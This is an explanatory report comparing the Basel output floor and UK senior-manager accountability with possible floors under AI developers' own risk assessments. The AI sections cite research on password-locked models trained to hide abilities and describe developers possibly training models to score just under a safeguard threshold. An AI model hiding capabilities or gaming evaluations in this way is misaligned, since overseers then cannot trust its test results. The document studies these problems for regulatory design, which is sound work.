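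Whether the output floor or the leverage ratio requires more capital depends on a bank's assets. Suppose a bank holds €900 million of its own government's bonds, with a risk weight of zero, and €100 million of company loans, with a risk weight of 100 per cent. Its standardised risk-weighted assets are €100 million. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, the 72.5 per cent floor requires €5.8 million of capital, while the 3 per cent leverage ratio requires €30 million. If a second bank holds €1 billion of company loans and no bonds, the floor requires €58 million and the leverage ratio €30 million.

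The drawback of a leverage limit is that a bank constrained by it needs as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling restaurant. Because the loan pays more interest, the bank has a reason to choose the riskier asset. The output floor is based on the standard rulebook, which at least roughly distinguishes safer assets from riskier ones. The Federal Reserve says its recent changes to the leverage rule for the largest American banks return the rule to being a backstop, so that it would not normally be the requirement that constrains them.

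Regulators can also stop using internal models for capital altogether. The Basel Committee counts a country that adopts only the standardised methods as complying with its rules. Banks then can't use flattering estimates to lower their capital requirements, whereas a floor only limits the reduction, and supervisors no longer have to approve models. But the risk weights lose all the information that let banks rank borrowers so consistently in 2013. The objections to crude standardised weights also carry more force, because requirements are based on 100 per cent of the standardised figure instead of a minimum of 72.5 per cent.

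### The European phase-in

The European Union has applied the floor since January 2025 and is raising it in steps. For the invented bank, with RWA of 76 from its approved methods and 140 under the standardised approach, the steps work out as follows:

| Year | Floor | Floor in RWA | RWA the bank must use | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50% | 70 | 76 | 6.08 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 77 | 6.16 |
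| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 84 | 6.72 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 91 | 7.28 |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 98 | 7.84 |
| 2030 onwards | 72.5% | 101.5 | 101.5 | 8.12 |

The output floor has so far barely affected even a bank that relies this heavily on models, so there is little evidence yet of how it affects lending.

Temporary exceptions weaken the floor further. Most European companies have no credit rating, and the standard weight for an unrated company is generally 100 per cent. Until the end of 2032, a bank may use 65 per cent in the floor calculation if it estimates the company's chance of default at no more than 0.5 per cent. That estimate comes from the bank's own model, so the floor partly depends on the model it is supposed to check. The error that Behn, Haselmann and Vig found in German banks' estimates was at least as large as this threshold. Member states can also allow lower weights on some mortgages,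 and the law lets the Commission extend the exceptions by up to four years.

The EU is also stricter than Basel in that it applies the floor to individual banks within a group as well as to the group. For example, a group might consist of a mortgage bank and a business lender. The mortgage bank's RWA is 20 by its models and 60 under the standardised approach, while the business lender's is 90 by its models and 100 under the standardised approach. The group's total is 110 by the models, and the floor raises it to 116. When the floor is applied to each bank separately, the mortgage bank must use 43.5 and the business lender 90, for a total of 133.5. A member state can waive the separate calculation for banks whose parent is in the same country.

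In 2026 the European Commission consulted on whether to change these rules. The European Banking Federation asked it to prolong the exceptions, apply the floor only to whole groups and make it more sensitive to risk. It also asked, with less emphasis, for a floor below 72.5 per cent. The ECB replied that it had no evidence of capital requirements holding back lending. In July the Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) promised "clear proposals" on the floor and on the exceptions for unrated companies and mortgages, but did not say what they would be. Euronews' *EU plans banking reform by early 2027 to unlock billions in investment* (2026) reports that the wider reform is due in early 2027.

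Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reports that France's supervisor wants permanent changes to the floor and that the Finnish and Dutch supervisors are resisting. Of the options Walker (2026) compares in *Rewriting the output floor*, making the exceptions to the floor permanent would give banks the largest reduction by 2033. The EU could then keep the 72.5 per cent in its law while lowering the figure that the percentage applies to.

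### Britain and the United States

Britain's output floor starts on 1 January 2027 and reaches 72.5 per cent in 2030, the same year as the EU's. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, had postponed it several times, most recently to see what the United States would do. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* compares the floor and other rules across countries, and describes how complex compliance is for international banks, which have to follow several versions.

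The United States already has a stricter floor. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the largest American banks have had to calculate their capital ratios under both the standardised approach and their own models, and the lower ratio must meet the requirement. Models can raise a bank's requirement but cannot reduce it below the standardised one, which amounts to a floor of 100 per cent.

In March 2026 American regulators proposed to replace the two calculations with one. The largest banks would no longer use internal models for credit or operational risk, and the proposal has no general output floor. Bowman (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, called the removal of credit models the proposal's most significant departure from the Basel agreement, and said American banks would face higher capital charges than their foreign competitors as a result.

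The missing American floor is therefore a weak argument for letting European banks use their credit models more freely, because the United States is abolishing such models. Arnal and Lannoo make much the same point. They are more worried about trading, where American banks would keep their models. In some cases, the standardised figure could serve as a ceiling on the requirement, because a bank could use it, with its supervisor's approval, when it is lower than the model's. If the model gave 120 and the standardised approach 100, the Basel rule would require 120, while the American rule could accept 100.

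The proposal is not yet final. On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to vote on the final rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

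## A floor under AI developers' own risk assessments

Under the output floor, a bank calculates two figures for its risk-weighted assets (RWA) in the same unit, and each extra euro of RWA means more capital. A similar rule for AI would need three things, which exist only in part: a developer's own estimate of how dangerous a model is, a standard estimate in the same unit, and a requirement that rises with the higher of the two.

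Developers make their own risk estimates, but many of these are not numbers, so a percentage floor like the 72.5 per cent floor for banks cannot be applied to them. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. The code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) lets a developer express a risk as a range of probabilities, as a position on a grid of likelihood and impact, or as a word such as "moderate".

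Standard estimates exist for a few abilities, mainly hacking. A developer could compare its own ExploitBench score for a model with one from the American and British institutes, if both used the same tasks and tried equally hard. The capital requirement is harder to copy, because a bank with slightly riskier loans needs slightly more capital, whereas AI safeguards mostly come in steps, such as limiting a model to vetted customers.

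### A floor on test scores

The most direct copy of the banking rule would make a government test score count whenever the developer's own score was much lower:

final score = max(developer's score, *f* × government's score)

Here is an invented example. A developer scores its model at 12 per cent on a cyber test, the government scores the same model at 40 per cent, and extra safeguards apply from 25 per cent. The outcome depends on the factor *f*:

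| Factor | Floor | Do the safeguards apply? | Government score that would trigger them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24% | No | 41.7% |
| 72.5% | 29% | Yes | 34.5% |
| 100% | 40% | Yes | 25% |

The answer changes at a factor of 62.5 per cent, and regulators have no theory for choosing a factor above or below that figure. Basel's 72.5 per cent was a compromise between countries, and its use for mortgages is no reason to apply it to hacking risk.

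The last column suggests a simpler rule. Because the safeguards either apply or don't, the formula amounts to two thresholds, 25 per cent for the developer's score and a higher one for the government's. A regulator might as well state the second threshold openly and defend it.

There is also a good case for a factor of 100 per cent. The standardised approach only roughly estimates a bank's losses, so a discount allows for the chance that the bank's loans are safer than estimated. But a model that has carried out 40 per cent of a set of attacks is capable of those attacks, even if its developer failed to get the same result.

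A discount could still allow for luck. If the test has 100 independent tasks, a score of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the lower end of the range is about 30 per cent, or three-quarters of the score. With 400 tasks, the lower end is about 35 per cent, or seven-eighths of the score. The discount should therefore shrink as the test gets longer, which a fixed factor would not do.

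### How much results depend on the tester

A floor on scores is useful only if testers get different results from the same model, and they can. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on one set of programming tasks had ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent, depending on the software testers built around it. That is a tenfold difference, compared with a little over threefold in the invented example.

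Further training can also reveal abilities that prompts miss. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A little further training on good examples often brought the ability back without the password. A tester who could only send prompts might have concluded that the models lacked the ability.

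Differences in method do not always matter, though. In a joint exercise on hacking, government testers from Britain, Australia and the EU ran the same two models on two public sets of tasks, first with common settings and then with variations. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one model did worse when testers made its output more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce in each attempt added almost no successes, and changing a single tool or prompt made no significant difference. However, the models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, which may have lowered their scores. The exercise was small, and the testers warn that more capable models may respond differently.

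Marking is another source of disagreement. In a second part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, testers used two AI models to judge whether agents had behaved safely and had people check the verdicts. The models disagreed with the people about 23 and 28 per cent of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), which ran a follow-up on data leaks, point out that human and automated marks may differ because of different opinions about a task and its context. In such cases neither mark is simply a mistake, and taking the worse of the two only favours the stricter opinion.

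In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models and published *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. In an OpenAI test of factual questions, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. How the tester counts refusals determines which company's models look better. The companies also cautioned against exact comparisons, because each knew its own models far better than the other's.

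These studies show that results vary, but not that developers' scores err in the developers' favour. The German loan data gave evidence of such a bias among banks because researchers could compare the banks' estimates with later defaults. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a series of paired scores from a developer and a government testing the same model for the same dangerous ability. Regulators would need these pairs before they could say how large a gap between the two scores is suspicious.

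### How developers set their thresholds

For biological weapons, developers rely mostly on written judgements, which can't serve as inputs to a formula. In its assessment of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes its two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

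OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a lower threshold much like CB-1. A model reaches the upper threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without people. A model that greatly helped an expert but could not replace one might therefore reach OpenAI's upper threshold but not Anthropic's.

*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) reports that Meta required mitigations only when a model had all the abilities needed for an attack, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when it had only some of them. Two companies could therefore get the same test results from identical models and reach opposite decisions about mitigations.

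Anthropic's 2026 decisions show how much judgement applying a threshold can involve. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers. It also decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short, "with some uncertainty". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that this model fell short too, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

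In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that it had not crossed the upper threshold. The public gets the same model under the name Fable 5.2, with strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains.

Each of these decisions may be right, but Anthropic chose which weaknesses disqualify a model, decided whether the model still had them, and could also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. The update may not have loosened the threshold, but a bank cannot rewrite the Basel formula between two reports.

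A government would also struggle to produce a second opinion quickly. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes how much the CB-2 decision depended on tests that people had to run. Such tests are slow to repeat, and a government would have to find its own experts. Anthropic is also moving away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of its system cards, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk. That may be a better way to assess a complicated danger, but it gives a regulator even less to put into a formula.

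### Minimum safeguards for a class of models

A regulator could instead set minimum safeguards. For example, any model that could help a novice make a known weapon would need filters on dangerous requests, checks on users who want the filters removed, and strong protection for its weights. The developer would have to provide these even if it argued that its model was safe with less. This design doesn't require measuring different dangers in a common unit, and it suits requirements that come in steps.

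Somebody must still decide which models belong in the class. If the developer decides, the floor depends on the judgement it is supposed to check, as it does under the European exception that lets banks use their own default estimates for unrated companies. A safer rule would put a model in the class if either the developer or a government tester concluded that it belonged there.

Ayobami proposes defining each class by a list of things a model can be observed to do. On his illustrative scale for AI autonomy, a model belongs in the third of four levels if, for instance, a research team using it works more than twice as fast as teams without it. One such demonstration is enough to place a model in a level, and each level has safeguards set in advance. The approach relies less on phrases such as "significant uplift", but it still requires some judgement, because a task that isn't on the list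 also counts if it is equally complex or dangerous.

Fixed safeguards can also be much too broad. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so it could offer the model for other uses while it worked on the problem. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut these blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. If a regulator had written the original blocks into a rule, biologists might have had to wait for a long consultation before the blocks were eased.

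This is a reason to fix the safeguards that change slowly and leave developers more freedom over the rest. Protection against theft is a good candidate for fixing. The EU code lists measures such as encrypting a model's weights, keeping a register of every copy and limiting the number of staff with direct access. A developer can depart from the list if it uses other measures that achieve the same aim. Filters change more often, so a rule might state which requests they must block and let the developer decide how.

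### Training compute as a trigger

A cruder approach relies on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold covered all the leading models when the code appeared, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). California and New York use a threshold ten times higher.

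A major advantage of compute over a test score is that a developer can't lower the compute figure by testing badly. The developer also knows roughly what the figure will be before training starts, and an inspector can check it against records of the chips used.

But it measures what went into a model instead of what the model can do. Suppose, as another invented example, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. If a model takes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and fall below the American threshold.

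Ayobami would therefore let regulators decide case by case on models between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He compares this with the Fed's discretion over banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because Silicon Valley Bank was in that range and had not taken a stress test when it failed.

Compute is also a poor guide to which safeguards a model needs. Two models trained with the same compute may differ greatly in how well they answer questions about viruses, just as two mortgages with the same weight under the 1988 accord could differ greatly in risk. Compute works better as a way to decide which developers must test their models and report the results.

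### What current rules require

California's law uses compute in this way, together with a revenue threshold. *California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and protection against theft. The law sets no minimum level for any of these. A developer could choose a threshold that no model will reach for years and still comply. It can also change its framework, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. An earlier and tougher California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down (Wharton, *SB 53*).

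New York came closer to setting a minimum. The first version of its RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, banned large developers from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required a yearly independent audit. Amendments in March 2026 removed both the ban and the audit requirement, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now lists almost the same topics as California's law and, like that law, lets developers set the thresholds.

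New York's version does give a new office the power to write rules, including further reporting requirements. The office will be part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. It probably could not use that power to set minimum safeguards, because the statute requires only that developers make disclosures and follow their own frameworks.

Illinois has kept the audit requirement in a July 2026 law, under which outside auditors must check every year, starting in 2028, whether large developers follow their frameworks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will not have to judge whether a framework is good enough. The Center calls the requirement modest and urges other states to set standards for adequate frameworks.

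The EU code sets more requirements for how developers assess risk. Developers that sign it must assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must define measurable levels of risk, and their testers must put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as likely misusers would. The code suggests that testers usually need at least 20 working days. It also generally requires outside evaluators, but a developer that searches properly and finds none can go ahead without them.

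Signatories must also add a safety margin in case their tests missed something. This is the closest current rules come to a floor under a developer's estimate, but the developer chooses the size of the margin and decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that because developers have to define their risk tolerance in advance, they cannot adjust it just before a release. That helps, but the code still allows them to update their frameworks if they record the reasons.

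The code's security rules can weaken over time. They don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model instead, but it means a model can lose its required protection when another company publishes the weights of a more capable one.

| Rule or proposal | Who sets the danger thresholds | Minimum content | Who checks whether the framework is good enough |
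|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developer | A list of topics | Nobody |
| New York | Developer | A similar list, with possible further reporting rules | Nobody, unless new rules provide for it |
| Illinois | Developer | A published framework | Nobody, since auditors check only compliance |
| EU code | Developer, in advance | Four dangers, testing methods and security measures | The Commission's AI Office |
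| ARI blueprint | Developer, subject to federal standards | Federal standards for five areas of risk | Government examiners |

### The ARI blueprint

The last row comes from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set binding minimum standards for every large developer's framework. The proposal covers much the same dangers as the EU code and adds AI systems that automate AI research. The rules would apply to any developer that had trained a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year.

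Government examiners would check that a developer followed its framework and that the framework met the federal standards. Private firms might later help with the first check, but the government would always keep responsibility for the second. ARI also borrows from banking the idea of a dedicated team to examine each developer's safety practices, like the Fed's permanent teams at the largest banks.

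In the later stages of the plan, two examiners would assess each developer in each area of risk, and any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. This would be better than applying the formula with a factor, which in the invented example turns scores of 12 and 40 per cent into 29 per cent regardless of why they differ. A review would look for the reason. The developer might have used a weak set of tools, for example, or the government might have counted attacks that didn't work.

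ARI's standards could rise, but safety margins could not fall below those of the previous cycle. If one developer showed that a stronger safety measure was practical, the regulator could require every developer to adopt it. These rules would stop developers from quietly weakening their safeguards. They could also make a company reluctant to try an expensive measure, unless it expected the resulting requirement to burden its rivals more.

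The ban on retreat would be hard to apply to a case like Fable 5's biology filters. ARI would allow technical requirements to loosen as safety research advances, provided the public is no less safe. Someone would have to decide whether removing 85 per cent of the blocks met that condition, and a cautious regulator might refuse the change simply because keeping the blocks was easier to defend.

### When the government's test is worse

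A developer usually knows its model better than a government tester does and has more time with it, so the government's test may be the worse one. Under a rule that takes the higher score, a government test that misses an ability does limited damage, because the developer's own higher score still counts. The main danger is a government score that is too high, which could lead to costly and unnecessary safeguards. If the developer disputes a hacking score, it can rerun the recorded attacks and show which ones failed. A disputed score for deception or manipulation would be harder to settle.

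Taking the higher score also gives a developer a reason to test lazily, since its own score can only add to its burden. A floor would therefore need rules for the developer's own testing, such as the EU code's standard for how hard testers must try.

### When the minimum becomes the target

A developer whose safeguards exceed the legal minimum may see the extra safeguards as a competitive disadvantage. Developers already watch one another. Ayobami points to a clause in a 2025 version of Anthropic's policy under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without adequate ones. A legal minimum would limit how far a company could lower its safeguards in response, though it might tempt some companies to do no more than the minimum.

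Scores encourage a different kind of targeting. If safeguards apply to models that score 25 per cent or more on a test, a developer has a strong reason to train its model to score 24. Minimum safeguards for a whole class of models are less vulnerable to this, especially if one successful demonstration is enough to put a model in the class.

### Why one number won't do

Basel's floor lets a high figure in one line offset a low one in another, which would make little sense for AI. A model that scores 40 per cent on a hacking test and 10 per cent on a biological one averages 25 per cent, but its weakness in biology doesn't reduce the risk from its hacking ability. Both the EU code and the ARI blueprint sensibly treat the dangers separately.

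Even separate floors suit some dangers better than others. A regulator can require filters once a model succeeds at hacking tests, because success demonstrates the skill. Misaligned behaviour depends on the situation, so passing a test does not show that a model will behave well elsewhere. The floor for misalignment should therefore not depend on test scores. A regulator could require monitoring and limited permissions for every agent that can spend money or change important systems.

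## Personal accountability for senior managers in finance

When a bank fails a stress test, or needs more capital because of the output floor, its shareholders bear most of the cost. By then the executives who took the risks may have collected their bonuses and left. Since 2016 Britain has tried to hold those executives personally accountable through the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR), which makes named people responsible for specific parts of a financial firm. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

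### Why so few bankers answered for the crisis

Before the crisis, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) approved senior bankers individually, but it could fine or ban them only if it showed what each person had done wrong. Large banks usually put big decisions through several committees. If a lending plan went badly, the head of lending might truthfully say that the risk committee had approved it, the head of risk that she had only advised, and the chief executive that he had relied on both. At HBOS, a large British bank rescued in 2008, the FSA fined only one executive, the head of corporate lending.

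In 2012, after regulators caught banks manipulating the benchmark interest rate LIBOR, the UK Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards. The commission published its final report, *Changing banking for good*, in 2013. It complained in UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* that senior figures had sheltered behind an "accountability firewall". The Bank of England's *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* quotes the commission's diagnosis that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned".

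Shared responsibility made misconduct hard to prove afterwards. It also gave each executive less reason to look closely for misconduct beforehand, because any blame would be split among a dozen people or fall on nobody.

### The parts of the regime

A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to a senior management role, such as chief executive, finance director or head of risk. The regulator considers whether the candidate is "fit and proper", a test that covers honesty, competence and financial soundness.

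Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they answer for. The firm also draws up a management responsibilities map, which *Embedding the Senior Manager and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (Jones, 2020) describes as a way for regulators to identify who is responsible for every area. The map should expose any gap between the statements, even if each one is accurate. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had no chief risk officer for most of 2022, the year before it failed. In Britain, someone could have covered the post for 12 weeks, after which the bank would have needed an approved successor.

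Under the "duty of responsibility", if a firm breaks a rule in a senior manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager for not doing what someone in that position could reasonably have done to prevent it. One of the conduct rules for senior managers similarly requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation, as Norton Rose Fulbright explains. Managers may delegate the work, but they still have to choose suitable people and check on them.

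Some staff below the senior managers, such as traders and mortgage advisers, could still do significant harm. The firm, not the regulator, must certify each year that they are fit for their jobs. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) describes these checks and the conduct rules, which apply to almost everyone except ancillary staff such as cleaners. The rules require people to act with integrity, use due skill, care and diligence, and be open with regulators.

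The Association of Corporate Treasurers reported that the commission also wanted prison sentences for reckless senior bankers. Parliament created a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, but defined it narrowly. Prosecutors must show that a senior manager's decision caused the bank to fail, that the manager knew it could, and that the manager's conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect. If Northern Rock had failed under the present law, prosecutors would have found it hard to prove that its chief executive knew of the danger, because he said a market freeze had seemed implausible.

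### Who has to prove what

The law Parliament passed in 2013 was harsher on senior managers than the one that took effect. Under the original version, if a firm broke a rule, the manager in charge of that area would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. CMS Law-Now's *Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards Final Report* (2013) had questioned whether such a proposal was compatible with the presumption of innocence when criminal proceedings ran alongside or followed the regulator's case.

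The government dropped this reversed burden of proof in October 2015, five months before the regime began, so regulators now have to prove that the manager's steps were inadequate. Andrew Bailey, who ran the PRA at the time, said the change made little difference to the substance of the regime. The government also announced that October that SM&CR would later cover nearly all financial firms.

Who bears the burden of proof matters little when records are good, because the evidence will usually show what the manager did. But if a bank's controls against money laundering fail and no document shows whether the responsible manager ever discussed the warnings, the missing record counts against the regulator under the present rule, and would count against the manager if the burden were reversed.

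Reversing the burden would therefore have given managers a stronger reason to document their decisions. It would also have put honest managers who inherited poor files at risk, and encouraged others to write documents mainly to protect themselves. Managers already have some reason to keep good records, since these are their best defence in an investigation, but the change removed the penalty for keeping none.

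### Jes Staley and the anonymous letters

In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters that criticised a recently hired senior employee and questioned the role of the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, in the appointment. Staley asked the bank's security staff to find out who had written one of the letters, but they did not succeed.

LexBlog lists three errors of judgement that the regulators found. Staley had a conflict of interest and should have kept his distance from the bank's investigation. He should not have tried to identify the author. And because he was not an expert on whistleblowing, he should have got express confirmation from Barclays' experts that his plan was allowed. The regulators concluded that he had breached the requirement to act with due skill, care and diligence, which applies to ordinary employees as well as chief executives.

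The PRA's *Final Notice* (2018) and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) each set Staley's fine at £458,900, or 10 per cent of his relevant annual income, before a 30 per cent discount for settling early. The discounted fines totalled £642,430, about 14 per cent of a year's income. He kept his job. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, noted that he had made no personal gain and that this was the first case brought under the regime.

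The case barely tested the regime's main idea, because Staley had given the instruction himself and the regulators didn't need a map or a statement of responsibilities to connect him with it. The same is true of a later, more serious case against him. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) fines him £1,107,306.92 and bans him from senior roles in finance because in 2019 he let Barclays send the regulator a misleading letter about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The FCA reached its decision in May 2023, but Staley challenged it in a tribunal, and the penalty took effect more than two years later.

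### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system. Another company in its Spanish parent's group had built the system and was to run it. The move went wrong and disrupted services for 5.2 million customers. Some waited more than six months for normal service, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. TSB paid £32.7 million in redress and a fine of £48.65 million.

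In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer. He was the senior manager responsible for the bank's dealings with the supplier, and the PRA judged him by the "reasonable steps" rule. According to the Bank of England, he did not ensure that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity, or that it got enough assurance that the supplier was ready to operate the new system. The Bank also says that he gave too little thought to whether he should investigate further before he told TSB's board that the supplier was ready.

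The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) sets the penalty at £116,600, reduced to £81,620 because he settled. The reduced penalty is about one six-hundredth of the fine on the bank and came five years after the failure.

Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK’s first enforcement action* points out that this was the first penalty for breaking one of the rules written specifically for senior managers. Abarca's case is much closer than Staley's to the fault the commission described. Abarca had not built the system. In 2008 he might have answered that the supplier had vouched for it and the board had approved it, but under SM&CR he was the named person who should have checked.

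Neither case settles how far managers are accountable for misconduct by their staff. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* raises this question and notes that the PRA criticised Abarca's own conduct, in particular the assurance he gave the board.

### Evidence that the regime changed behaviour

The main official assessment is the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), in which around 95 per cent of the 120 firms surveyed said that the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that these were fewer than 10 per cent of some 1,500 regulated firms. Sample size is a minor problem, since a random sample of 120 would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points. The bigger problem is that the firms were answering their own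 supervisor, which had helped to design the regime, so they had little to gain by reporting that their managers' behaviour had not changed.

The PRA did report some unwelcome effects, including a lack of diversity in recruitment, according to DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime*. That is plausible, because firms can more easily defend a candidate to a regulator if the candidate has already held a similar post.

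The evidence on enforcement is firmer, though there is little of it. Sheen's *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* reports that a freedom of information request showed the FCA had opened 34 investigations in nearly five years and completed one successful action. In April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and 16 into other people, according to Macfarlanes. An open investigation may end without any action, so the number of investigations doesn't show how much misconduct the FCA found.

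Researchers would have trouble isolating the effect of SM&CR even with better data. It took effect at every British bank on the same day in March 2016, which left no similar British banks without it to compare against, and capital rules were tightening at the same time. Its extension to most other financial firms in December 2019 might have allowed a comparison, but the pandemic followed within months.

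Historical evidence suggests that personal liability can affect how bankers behave. In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in New England in the 1860s and 1870s, when new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. The laws covered only couples who married after they took effect, so two bankers in the same town could have very different amounts at stake. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more against their capital, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression that began in 1873.

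This is good evidence that bankers take fewer risks when a failure would ruin them. It is weaker support for SM&CR, because those bankers risked much of their families' wealth, whereas Staley's two fines in 2018 came to about a seventh of his annual income.

### Prevention and punishment

According to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), the PRA regards SM&CR as mainly a tool for supervisors and acknowledges that enforcement cases take a long time. On this view, most of the benefit comes before anything goes wrong and can't be measured by counting fines. A supervisor who is worried about a bank's computer systems knows which executive to call. That executive is named in a statement of responsibilities, and so has a reason to ask awkward questions before signing anything off. A firm may also decide not to put forward a weak candidate whom the regulator would probably reject.

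A low number of penalties would be equally consistent with this account and with managers having learned that regulators seldom pursue them, so the count alone can't show whether the account is right.

Suppose a manager believes that neglecting a risk carries a 2 per cent chance of a successful case against her. If the penalty is 14 per cent of a year's pay, her expected cost is about 0.3 per cent of a year's pay, which is trivial compared with a bonus. A ban that costs her five years' pay raises that to 10 per cent. The regime must therefore deter managers mostly by threatening their careers, including through the damage an investigation does even if it ends without a penalty.

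The claim that the regime works by prevention is believable, and it explains why supervisors value the regime even though they seldom enforce it. But managers have reason to take the threat to their careers seriously only if supervisors sometimes bring cases, and a five-year gap between a failure and a fine makes the connection between them hard to see.

### Australia, Ireland and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

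Australia introduced a similar regime for its largest banks in 2018. In 2024 it began to replace this with the Financial Accountability Regime, which now also covers insurers and pension funds. Firms register their accountable executives, but the regulators do not approve them first. A firm must generally hold back 40 per cent of an executive's bonus for at least four years and reduce it if the executive fails in their duties. The regulators can also disqualify an executive, but failing to take reasonable steps does not by itself lead to a fine. The financial penalty is therefore mainly lost pay, and the firm helps decide how much.

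Ireland's rules are closer to Britain's, with central bank approval, statements of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps. They have applied to executives of banks, insurers and some investment firms since July 2024. Until then, the Central Bank of Ireland generally had to prove that a firm had broken the rules before it could penalise anyone who took part. It can now proceed against an individual directly. Both countries' current rules are too new for much to be known about their results.

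The United States took a different approach in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The former heads of both companies said they had not known the accounts were false. Under the act, the chief executive and finance chief of every listed company must certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially false statement, and that they are responsible for the company's financial controls. Wilfully certifying a false report can bring up to 20 years in prison.

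Executives can still plead ignorance after signing, though the signature makes it harder. Richard Scrushy, former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, even though several of his former finance chiefs had admitted fraud and testified against him.

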